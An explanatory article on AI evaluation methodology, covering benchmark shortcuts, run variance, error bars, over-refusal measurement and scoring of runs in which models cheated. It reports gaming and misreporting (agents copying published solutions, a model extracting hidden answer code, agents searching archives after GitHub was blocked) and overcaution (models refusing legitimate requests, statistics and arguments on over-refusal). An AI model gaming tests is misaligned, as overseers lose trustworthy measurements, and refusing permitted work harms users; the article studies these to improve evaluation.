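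BenchJack's near-perfect scores show what an agent could do to a benchmark, but not that any published score came from cheating. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things an auditor has to establish: that the test exposes a shortcut, that the agent uses it, and that the grader gives credit for the result. An agent that opens a hidden answer file but doesn't use it hasn't inflated its score, and neither has one that copies the answers and still gets zero.

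On WildClawBench, a benchmark of long everyday tasks, the grader once gave full marks to an empty submission. Shao and colleagues count this as a misleading score, even though the agent hadn't exploited anything.

An auditor may find a different weakness from the one that agents use. BenchJack exploited nearly all of SWE-bench Verified through its trusted output. Shao and colleagues examined 106 runs that had already looked suspicious on the same benchmark, and found misleading results in 23. The agent had found a published solution in all 23 and had not tampered with the grading in any of them. Their detector misses some cases, and a stronger model might behave differently, but a developer with limited time would have good reason to deal with the published solutions first.

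Some faults are also hard to recognise in advance. In one test that Shao and colleagues examined, an agent had to infer from data which variables caused which others. The program that generated the data always listed causes before effects. A solution that relied on this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without it. The code looked like an ordinary solution and touched no hidden files, and the fault does not exactly match any of BenchJack's eight classes. Shao and colleagues recommend a new audit whenever the tasks, agents, software or graders change, because a stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier ones missed.

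BenchJack also assumes that whoever runs the test is honest. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes a company that stored encrypted solutions inside its agent. Moving the grader to a separate sandbox wouldn't prevent that.

### Tools that the job requires

Tight isolation can take away tools that an agent needs. Adams and colleagues tried blocking GitHub, where many public software projects keep their code, so that agents couldn't look up the original fixes. But the benchmark software needed GitHub to install components, and programmers have good reasons to read other projects' code there. The block helped with the SWE-bench tasks, although some agents then searched web archives and other sites for the same fixes.

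Cutting off the internet altogether would make some tasks impossible, such as one in Terminal-Bench that requires a video from YouTube. It would also prevent the evaluator from measuring how well an agent finds information, which is part of most programming jobs. The Agent-Eval Checklist proposes letting the agent reach only the sites that a task requires. This works less well when one site holds both a component the agent needs and the solution it shouldn't see.

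It isn't always clear which searches count as cheating. In another Terminal-Bench task, an agent had to recreate a program that draws images by tracing rays of light. The agent found smallpt, a short published program that does something similar, and used it for ideas without copying it directly. Adams and colleagues point out that relating a new problem to a solved one is an important engineering skill.

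They conclude that benchmark design alone can't stop agents with network access from finding published solutions, so they also tried instructing the model not to copy solutions from the web or the project's history. In early tests on a model especially prone to reward hacking, this reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. The instruction also made the rule explicit, so an evaluator could fairly penalise a model for breaking it.

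## How much variation between runs and wordings should a test forgive?

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, even when neither the agent nor the task has changed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a test should expose this inconsistency, as certification does in aviation and nuclear power. They say an agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten may be a useful assistant but should not act unsupervised. Other evaluators object that a strict test often uses a single run and a single wording, so an agent can fail because of bad luck or an awkward phrase rather than a lack of ability.

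People tend to confuse three kinds of variation. Repeated runs differ because models choose their words partly at random. Answers also change with the wording and layout of the prompt. And a model may solve the same problem in several legitimate ways, all of which a good grader should accept. Rabanser and colleagues, however, base one ninth of their overall reliability score on whether an agent takes similar steps each time, because that makes its work easier to audit. An agent that solved every task but took a different route each time would lose marks. They accept that evaluators of creative work may want to drop this measure.

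### The same agent, run again

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They used three models, each with two agent programs and two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. They ran each combination ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. A developer who ran two versions of an agent once each could therefore see a 3-point improvement that was only luck.

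Setting the temperature to zero doesn't eliminate variation between runs. In theory the model always picks the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), but tiny rounding differences can still change the choice. In one task, two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens, then one searched a single file and the other a whole directory. The first put its new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second passed. A zero temperature can also change the ability being tested. With one of the agent programs, the model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero.

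A benchmark's total score can stay steady between runs while results on individual tasks vary widely. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran the model GLM-5.1 five times, and its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But the model passed 16 of the 32 scenarios in some runs and failed them in others. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A buyer who wants an agent for expense claims learns little from a stable average over many other tasks.

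In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of an agent with a model 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. Results typically varied more between runs of the same pairing than average results did between pairings. Comparisons using three runs per pairing put the worse pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. The researchers estimate that a reliable ranking would take between 39 and 113 runs of each pairing.

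Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency separately from accuracy. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. If a model succeeds on a task with probability p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when it always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a consistency of 0.64. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth is also 90% accurate, but its consistency is 1. The second agent is easier to work with, because its user can learn which tasks not to give it. All 15 models had low consistency, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones.

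### The same question, reworded

Early studies found that layout alone could have a large effect on accuracy. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports that changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning moved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 points.

The effects on later models are smaller but haven't gone away. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. The table shows how many points each model lost under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over the six benchmarks.

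| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Stray characters around the question | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

A single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This count includes cases where only two closely matched models changed places, so the result is less serious than it sounds. Each model answered each version only once, so some of the differences are ordinary variation between runs. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat their estimate of the effect of wording as an upper bound.

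*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the variation between prompt wordings to the grading method. The study gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates. A common way to grade multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to the options, without reading any written answer. With that method, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judge graded its written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's.

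*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports an example of the same fault. In a trial run, a misleading hint seemed to cut a model's accuracy from 38.5% to zero. The prompt had asked for a citation, and the grading program treated the citation as part of the answer. Once the researchers deleted the citation, all 800 responses were correct, with or without the hint.

Better grading doesn't remove all the variation between wordings. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 300 questions, and for 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 prompt templates changed whether the model was right. Average accuracy barely moved because the gains and losses cancelled out.

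An evaluator also has to decide whose wording to use. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) found that optimizing the prompt raised average accuracy by 6% on HELM, a well-known benchmark suite, and changed the rankings on five of seven benchmarks. Optimized prompts show what a model can do with expert help, but most people don't write like prompt engineers. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared real requests to coding agents with the problem descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the real requests were casually written, and about 88% stated the problem and little or nothing else, compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions. Realistic requests lowered the success rates of seven models by 6.4 points on average.

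Some of that drop comes from missing information rather than brittleness, because a short request may leave out what the user wants and no model can be sure of guessing it. But if users write such requests, the lower figure better predicts the results they will get.

### One success or every success

Evaluators who run each task several times can summarise the results in two ways. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

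pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If a model has a 90% chance of passing a task on each of eight independent runs, its chance of passing at least once (pass@8) is 0.99999999, while its chance of passing every time (pass^8) is only 0.43.

On a benchmark, the evaluator has to calculate both figures for each task and then average each figure across tasks, because tasks differ in difficulty. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks in an average run. If it had the same 63.5% chance on every task, it would solve 99% of them at least once in five runs and only 10% all five times. The real figures were 76.2% and 49.1%. So it solved about half the tasks every time and never solved about a quarter, while its success on the remaining 27% depended on luck.

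Pass@k suits tasks where something can reliably identify a good attempt. A mathematician with a proof checker can discard seven failed proofs and keep the eighth. It also suits tests for dangerous abilities, since an attacker can keep trying and may need to succeed only once. Without a way to recognise the good attempt, the user has eight conflicting answers, and pass@k overstates how useful the system is. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that keeping the best of three attempts, after discarding any that broke the rules, reliably produced a better flight-delay program, but they could compare the three on a separate set of flights.

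Pass^k suits an agent whose every action takes effect, such as one that issues refunds. The model that scores 0.43 with k = 8 scores only 0.12 with k = 20, so an evaluator should set k to the number of successes in a row the user needs.

### When one failure fails the test

Some tests allow no failures, which is pass^k with k equal to the number of items. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule on average once in 1,000 items. Its chance of passing a 1,000-item test is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the evaluator extends the test to 5,000 items to make it more thorough, the chance falls below 1%, even though the model is as safe as before.

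A limit on the failure rate avoids this. The table compares that model with one that fails four times as often, under a rule that allows no failures and one that allows failures on up to 0.2% of items.

| Items in the test | No failures allowed: 1 lapse in 1,000 | No failures allowed: 4 in 1,000 | Up to 0.2% allowed: 1 in 1,000 | Up to 0.2% allowed: 4 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% passes | 13% | 91% | 41% |
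| 1,000 | 37% | 2% | 92% | 24% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 99% | 1% |

A longer test is better at telling the two models apart with a failure limit of 0.2%, but when no failures are allowed, a long enough test will fail both.

A model with a perfect result may also still fail some of the time. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 such trials can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

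One lapse in 1,000 is a lot for a service that handles a million requests a day, as people who favour zero tolerance can point out. That is a good reason to set a lower limit and run a test long enough to check it, but the limit can still be above zero. Even aviation sets its target as a rate. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US regulator's figure of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which test flights alone could not confirm.

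### Rankings that chance can produce

A benchmark's questions are only some of those the evaluator could have asked, and a different selection would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the likely size of this error. If a model gets a share s of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

√(s(1 − s)/n)

and an interval of about two standard errors on either side of the score will contain the true value in about 95% of such tests. For a model that scores 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is 1.8 points, so its true score probably lies between 76.5% and 83.5%.

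Repeating a test reduces only the part of the error that comes from the model's randomness. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question four times halves the single-run variance, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. This limits what Rabanser and colleagues could learn from τ-bench, where they used only the 26 airline tasks with sound answer keys. A single run that scored 80% on those tasks would have a standard error of about 8 points, and running the tasks five times can remove only some of that error.

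Miller uses two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how a ranking can disappear. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and by 2.7 on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, so Dreadnought looks better on two of the three tests.

HumanEval has only 164 tasks, too few to support a lead of 3.1 points. MGSM has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems, each in ten languages. A model that can't solve a problem in French will often fail it in German too, so the ten versions provide much less evidence than ten separate problems would. If all 2,500 questions were independent, the margin of error on the gap would be about 2.3 points and Dreadnought's lead would look real. Miller instead treats each problem as a cluster and finds that the true gap could be anywhere from 6.1 points in Dreadnought's favour to 0.7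 in Galleon's. Only Galleon's lead on MATH is clearly more than chance.

DROP is a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Treating the questions about each passage as a cluster made the standard error of a real model's score three times as large. Repeated runs of one task also form a cluster, so five runs of 100 tasks don't count as 500 independent tasks.

Evaluators can recover some precision by comparing models question by question. When two models take the same test, a hard question tends to lower both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes much of that shared effect. On MATH, pairing reduces the standard error of the gap between Galleon and Dreadnought from about 1.0 point to 0.7. Miller estimates that, even with pairing, a benchmark needs about 1,000 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference reliably.

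If the evaluator cares only about the benchmark's own tasks, more runs are enough to detect small improvements. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified typically takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36.

### Stopping when the estimate is good enough

Many evaluators can't afford 36 runs of an agent benchmark. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has released a free tool, optstop, that determines during a test when to stop repeating a task and when to stop testing a whole group of tasks. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the tool tracks the range in which the true score probably lies and stops when that range is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking. If neither happens, the test runs to its planned length.

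Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested an early-stopping tool in nine settings, with about 200 questions each and ten repeats per question. The tool would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned trials, and stopping early changed the score by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 at most. Ten repeats is a lot, and AISI acknowledges that the tool would save less if fewer were planned. The questions also have to come in random order, because a run of easy ones at the start could end the test too soon.

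When a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, optstop requires a much narrower range before it stops, because a single rare success may be what the evaluator is looking for. It doesn't do this when a model succeeds more than 99% of the time, so an evaluator looking for rare lapses should count each lapse as a "success". They should also require more precision than Pilditch, whose tests could stop once the range was 5 points wide. That is far too wide to distinguish one lapse in 1,000 from ten.

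### Choosing a limit for a particular use

A test can allow a single failed run and still set a strict limit on how often failures happen. That limit should depend on the failure rate that the people deploying the model can tolerate, and they need to measure that rate on requests worded the way their users word them.

Suppose a shop wants an agent to issue refunds without supervision and can bear one wrong refund in 200. It could collect real messages from customers, with their typos and missing details, and run the agent once on each. If the agent had no failures in 600 messages, the shop could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in 200. Allowing one failure would take about 950 messages, and allowing two would take about 1,260. The shop has to choose one of these plans before it starts, because otherwise it could keep extending the test until the agent passed by luck. If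 an employee checked every refund before it went out, the shop could accept a much less reliable agent.

The overall error rate can still hide a problem with one group of customers. If one message in 20 comes from somebody writing in a second language, and the agent gets one in 20 of those wrong, that adds only one wrong refund per 400 messages. The agent could pass the test while treating those customers badly, so the shop should set a separate error limit for them and collect enough of their messages to check it.

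## When do penalties make a model safer, and when only more likely to refuse?

The shop's refund agent could meet any limit on wrong refunds by refusing every refund. The shop would soon notice, because customers would complain, but a safety test made up only of harmful requests would miss the same fault in a chatbot. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that refuses everything as perfectly harmless and completely useless.

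Over-refusal means declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. People who favour heavy penalties for harmful answers can argue that an over-refusal usually wastes a few minutes, while helping someone build a weapon could kill people. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help somebody with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Given that risk, refusing some harmless questions may well be justified, though supporters and opponents of heavy penalties disagree about how many.

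### The chance of harm at which refusing pays

Suppose a test charges H points for answering a harmful request and R points for refusing a legitimate one. If a request has a probability q of being harmful, answering it costs qH on average and refusing it costs (1 − q)R. Refusing is cheaper when

q > R / (R + H)

This rule has the same form as the one for when to answer a factual question. With H = 9 and R = 1, a model should refuse when the chance of harm is above 10%. With H = 99, the threshold is 1%. If 2% of people who ask what dose of a painkiller is dangerous mean harm, the model should answer when H = 9 and refuse when H = 99.

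If the test never penalizes refusal, R is 0 and so is the threshold. Refusing is then the best choice for any request with the slightest chance of harm, and it loses no points even when there is no chance of harm. A rule that allows no harmful answers has almost the same effect, because it makes H unlimited.

Raising H lowers the threshold but doesn't make the model better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones, so unless that ability improves, the model refuses more of both. To become safer without refusing more legitimate requests, it has to estimate q better or find a safe way to answer. Information about the user can help it estimate q. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk.

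### How a balanced test hides mistaken refusals

Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A strict model refuses 99% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, while a lenient model refuses 95% and 0.5%.

| | Strict model | Lenient model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions on a test that is half harmful | 97% | 97.25% |
| Harmful requests answered, per 100,000 requests | 1 | 5 |
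| Legitimate requests refused, per 100,000 requests | 4,995 | about 500 |

The strict model refuses 99 harmful requests and 4,995 legitimate ones, so about 98% of its refusals are mistaken. On a test with 500 requests of each kind, it would refuse 495 harmful requests and 25 legitimate ones, so fewer than 5% of its refusals would be mistaken. The rates differ because harmful requests make up a much larger share of the test than of real traffic.

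The balanced test also gives the two models nearly equal scores. In use, the strict model prevents four more harmful answers and makes about 4,500 more mistaken refusals. This is worthwhile only if one harmful answer does more damage than about 1,120 mistaken refusals. Help with a weapon probably does that much damage, but an insulting joke doesn't.

Suppose an evaluation gives equal weight to the share of harmful requests a model answers and the share of harmless requests it refuses. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, one harmful answer then counts as much as 999 mistaken refusals. An evaluator may want that ratio, but should choose it deliberately rather than assume that equal weights are neutral.

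### Testing both kinds of request

Röttger and colleagues built XSTest to detect models that refuse safe questions because of alarming words. It has 250 safe questions, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). To detect models that answer everything, it also has 200 unsafe questions that differ from the safe ones by small edits, such as how to kill a person.

With its original system prompt (standing instructions given before a conversation), Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. For example, it wouldn't explain how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14% of the safe questions. Mistral's model fully refused only 0.8% of them, but it complied with even the most unsafe questions. Adding a protective system prompt made it safer but raised its full refusals of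 safe questions to 9.6%. GPT-4 struck a better balance, fully refusing 6.4% of the safe questions and failing to refuse only one unsafe question.

XSTest soon became too easy for newer models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write harmful requests and rewrite them as harmless ones that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models then voted on which rewritten prompts were safe. The benchmark has 80,000 of these prompts, including a harder subset of about 1,000, and 600 harmful prompts as a control. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89, so safer models usually refused more legitimate requests too.

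That correlation describes the models of the time and doesn't prove that making a model safer always makes it less helpful. Some of the "safe" prompts may also be harmful. In an example by Cui and colleagues, 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are still toxic, or about 1,400 out of 80,000. The hard subset consists of prompts that several leading models refused, so it probably contains a higher proportion of toxic prompts. A model that rightly refuses these loses marks for over-refusal.

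More recent figures show that models can improve on both measures. Anthropic tests its models on harmful and benign requests covering the same 16 policy areas in seven languages. It reports results for the model alone and for the model on claude.ai, its consumer website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, alone → claude.ai | Benign requests refused, alone → claude.ai |
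|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% → 99.53% | 0% → 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% → 98.54% | 0.09% → 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% → 99.20% | 0.59% → 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% → 99.54% | 0.01% → 0.59% |

The system prompt made every model safer and also more likely to refuse. But on claude.ai, Fable 5.1 was both safer and less likely to refuse than Sonnet 5, so the two models don't just apply different thresholds to the same judgement.

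The benign requests in that test are clearly appropriate to answer. Harder cases are *dual-use*: the same information could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The task is the same within each set, but the target is first an ordinary human protein, then one from a dangerous germ, and then a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. Refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95% across 19 models.

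A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model is selective, so Weidener and colleagues take the share of dual-use requests it refuses and subtract the share of benign requests it refuses. Grok 4.20 had the largest difference, 0.787, although it ranked seventh for refusals overall. A model that refused 95% of all the requests couldn't score above 0.15, because it would have to refuse at least 85% of the benign ones.

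But a large difference doesn't prove that the model refuses the right requests. One of the dual-use prompts asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards a treatment. Weidener and colleagues therefore added 15 requests that are plainly aimed at harm. Three models refused only one of 75 attempts at these, so their low refusal rates elsewhere aren't evidence of good judgement.

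Agents face a similar choice when they decide whether to act. In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), models held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have acted, and acted in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. Always acting would score 52.8% for accuracy and never acting would score 47.2%, so an agent can't score well by doing either. The benchmark has about twice as many cases designed to expose over-refusal as cases designed to expose the opposite error, and 28.1% is not an estimate of how often agents hesitate in ordinary work.

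### Filters outside the model

Anthropic ran its paired tests without its production *classifiers*, separate programs that screen for dangerous requests and can stop the main model from replying. Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of benign requests in those tests, but outside evaluators saw far more refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 declined about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long jobs, after science questions triggered its safeguards. The testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

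When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In a launch statement quoted by Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch. That is compatible with the evaluators' results because most people rarely ask about biology, but a biologist might still lose access to Fable 5 for most of a day's work.

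A mistaken block does less damage if the request is passed to another model. If an answer from Opus 4.8 is 80% as useful to a legitimate user, R falls from 1 to 0.2. With H = 9, the threshold for blocking then falls from 10% to about 2%, so a stricter filter is reasonable if the older model can't be used to do the same harm.

The switch also complicates benchmark scores. Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5. One included the answers from Opus 4.8, which is closer to what a customer receives. The other counted every refusal as a failure, so it measures how much of the work Fable 5 itself completed.

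According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to avoid false alarms, but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology. Such a large cut suggests that many of the earlier blocks were mistaken, though we can't tell from the percentage alone how many had prevented harm.

### What counts as a refusal

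A simple way to count refusals is to search the start of each response for phrases such as "I'm sorry". Cui and colleagues found that this came within 2.4 percentage points of GPT-4's judgement on the samples they checked. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) instead used two judges from other model families and counted a reply as a refusal only when both agreed. This takes more computation but doesn't depend on how a reply begins.

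A model may apologise and then give a useful answer. When someone asked Llama 2 for ways to kill time at an airport, it first declined to promote harmful activities and then suggested some pastimes. Röttger and colleagues labelled such replies by hand as partial refusals. A refusal can also begin politely and never use a stock phrase. Weidener and colleagues compared phrase matching with a panel of model judges on 150 responses. The two methods disagreed on four, all of them hedged refusals that phrase matching had missed.

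Some refusals contain no text from the model because a classifier stopped it from replying. Jordan recorded these blocks separately, which is sensible because retraining the model wouldn't remove them.

An opening phrase can also make an unsafe answer look safe. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 sometimes declined the explicit request and then gave related practical detail. A grader that read only the first sentence would have passed those responses.

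### Grading the answer instead of the decision

In 2025, OpenAI changed its safety training to judge what an answer contains. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains the change with two differently worded requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. The older model o3 answered the more neutral version in full and flatly refused the other, because OpenAI had trained it to judge the user's apparent intent.

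Under the new method, called safe completion, a model can answer fully, give only general information, or decline and suggest a safe alternative. During training, one grader scores how helpful the response is (h) and another how safe it is (s), both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

Suppose a full answer to a dual-use question is very helpful but clearly unsafe (h = 1, s = 0), a bare refusal is safe but nearly useless (h = 0.1, s = 1), and a general answer is safe and fairly useful (h = 0.6, s = 1). If the reward is h × s, they get 0, 0.1 and 0.6. If it were h + s, the unsafe answer would get 1.0, almost as much as the refusal's 1.1. Multiplying prevents helpfulness from making up for danger, and it still rewards the general answer more than the bare refusal.

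Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5, the first model trained this way, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones, and its safe answers were more helpful. But GPT-5 was stronger in other respects too, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

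A controlled experiment changed only the safety training. Safety improved on dual-use prompts and stayed about the same on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on dual-use and benign prompts, and by more than 1 point on a four-point scale on malicious ones. The larger gain is partly due to the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and safety advice or a suitable alternative up to 3, though someone with bad intentions may find these no more helpful than a refusal.

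In a separate check, people who were not shown OpenAI's policy compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal or dangerous activities. They judged 90% of the answers safe after the new training and 87% after refusal training. They found the newly trained model's answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

The remaining failures were also less serious. Among GPT-5's unsafe answers to biology prompts, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Counting unsafe answers would not reveal this improvement.

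OpenAI has kept this approach. Its main safety measure for GPT-6 Astra is the safe completion rate, the share of responses that contain nothing OpenAI's policy forbids. On its own, this measure is as one-sided as a count of refusals, because a model that always declined would score 100%. So OpenAI also charts safety against helpfulness on legitimate requests, and reports that Astra improves on its predecessors in both. The prompts in its main safety benchmarks are deliberately difficult, so error rates on them don't apply to ordinary traffic.

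*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method meant to improve refusals without changing which requests a model refuses. The method steers refusals towards an explanation and a constructive alternative.

### Measuring harm and lost help on the same traffic

To decide whether a stricter setting is worthwhile, a developer could run the current and stricter versions on the same sample of real requests, then count how many more harmful answers the stricter version prevents and how many more legitimate users it turns away or sends to a weaker model. The stricter version is better if the first number times H exceeds the second times R.

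Anthropic has done part of this for cybersecurity. It used a language model to sort real requests for help finding security flaws, then measured how often its classifiers blocked searches of source code, which it considers mostly defensive, and of compiled programs, which it considers more useful to attackers. Fable 5.1 blocked less of the defensive work than Fable 5, partly because Anthropic had decided to allow searches of source code. Because Fable 5.1 is more capable than Opus 5, Anthropic still gave it a wider safety margin, and it accepts that this blocks some harmless work.

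Such a comparison is difficult because harmful requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about 10 harmful ones. The developer can add more harmful requests to the sample and then weight the results to match real traffic. If a model judge labels the requests and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones as harmful, then at the same rate it will flag 999 legitimate requests in 100,000, and at most 100 harmful ones. People should therefore check the requests that the judge flags before anyone counts a block as harm prevented.

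Also, a refusal prevents harm only if the person can't easily get the same help elsewhere. H should therefore measure the additional harm that an answer makes possible, which may be small for facts in any textbook and very large for expert help with a weapon. Nobody can measure the harm from weapons help by waiting to see what happens, so specialists have to estimate it from tests of what the model enables people to do. Two developers with the same error rates may choose different thresholds because they disagree about that estimate. If they published the H and R they used, others could see why.

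## How should a run that broke the rules be scored?

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR got three very different results and didn't trust any of them, because the result depended mainly on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated.

| How METR treated cheating runs | 50% time horizon (95% confidence interval) |
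|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Removed from the data | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | over 270 hours |

METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same agent software.

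According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test has over 100 tasks, the longest of which take a person about a day. An estimate of 270 hours is therefore far beyond anything METR tested. Removing the cheating runs didn't help, because it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

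### What each scoring rule assumes

The three rules make different assumptions about whether the model could have done the task honestly. Suppose a model makes n runs, of which s are honest successes and c are cheats, and it would have passed a share h of the cheated runs without cheating. Its honest success rate is then

(s + hc) / n

The overall score depends on h, the success rate assigned to runs in which the model cheated. Scoring those runs as failures sets h to 0, and scoring them as successes sets it to 1. Removing them has the same effect as setting h to the model's success rate on its honest runs, as if it had cheated on tasks at random.

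Suppose a model makes 100 runs, with 50 honest successes, 20 honest failures and 30 cheats. It scores 50% if cheats count as failures, 80% if they count as passes and 71% if the evaluator removes them. Suppose also that half the runs were on easy tasks, where the model never cheated and passed 45 out of 50. On the hard tasks, it cheated 30 times, passed honestly 5 times and failed honestly 15 times. Removing the cheats amounts to assuming that the model would have passed 71% of those runs honestly, which is unlikely because it passed only 25% of its honest runs on hard tasks. If it would have passed 25% of the runs it cheated on (h = 25%), the score is 57.5%. The evaluator needs some honest runs on the hard tasks to make this correction, and several of METR's hard tasks had none.

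The best rule also depends on who will use the score. A company that wants working software gets nothing from a run that only fooled the tests, so it should count the run as a failure even if the model could have done the job. If an evaluator is checking whether a model has a dangerous ability, a failing mark may hide that ability, so the evaluator should take the higher scores seriously until there is evidence against them.

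When cheating is rare, the choice of how to score cheating runs hardly matters, because the highest and lowest possible pass rates differ by only c/n, the fraction of runs that cheated. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), suggests discarding cheating runs when they are rare and adding an automatic check that fails them when they are common. A time horizon is more sensitive to this choice than a pass rate, since a few long tasks can change it a great deal.

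### Two definitions of cheating

CAISI judges cheating by the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the prompt stated a rule or the model should have understood it. NIST adds that loopholes are unfair to models that follow the intent of the instructions. The UK AISI's July 2026 study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, instead counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit.

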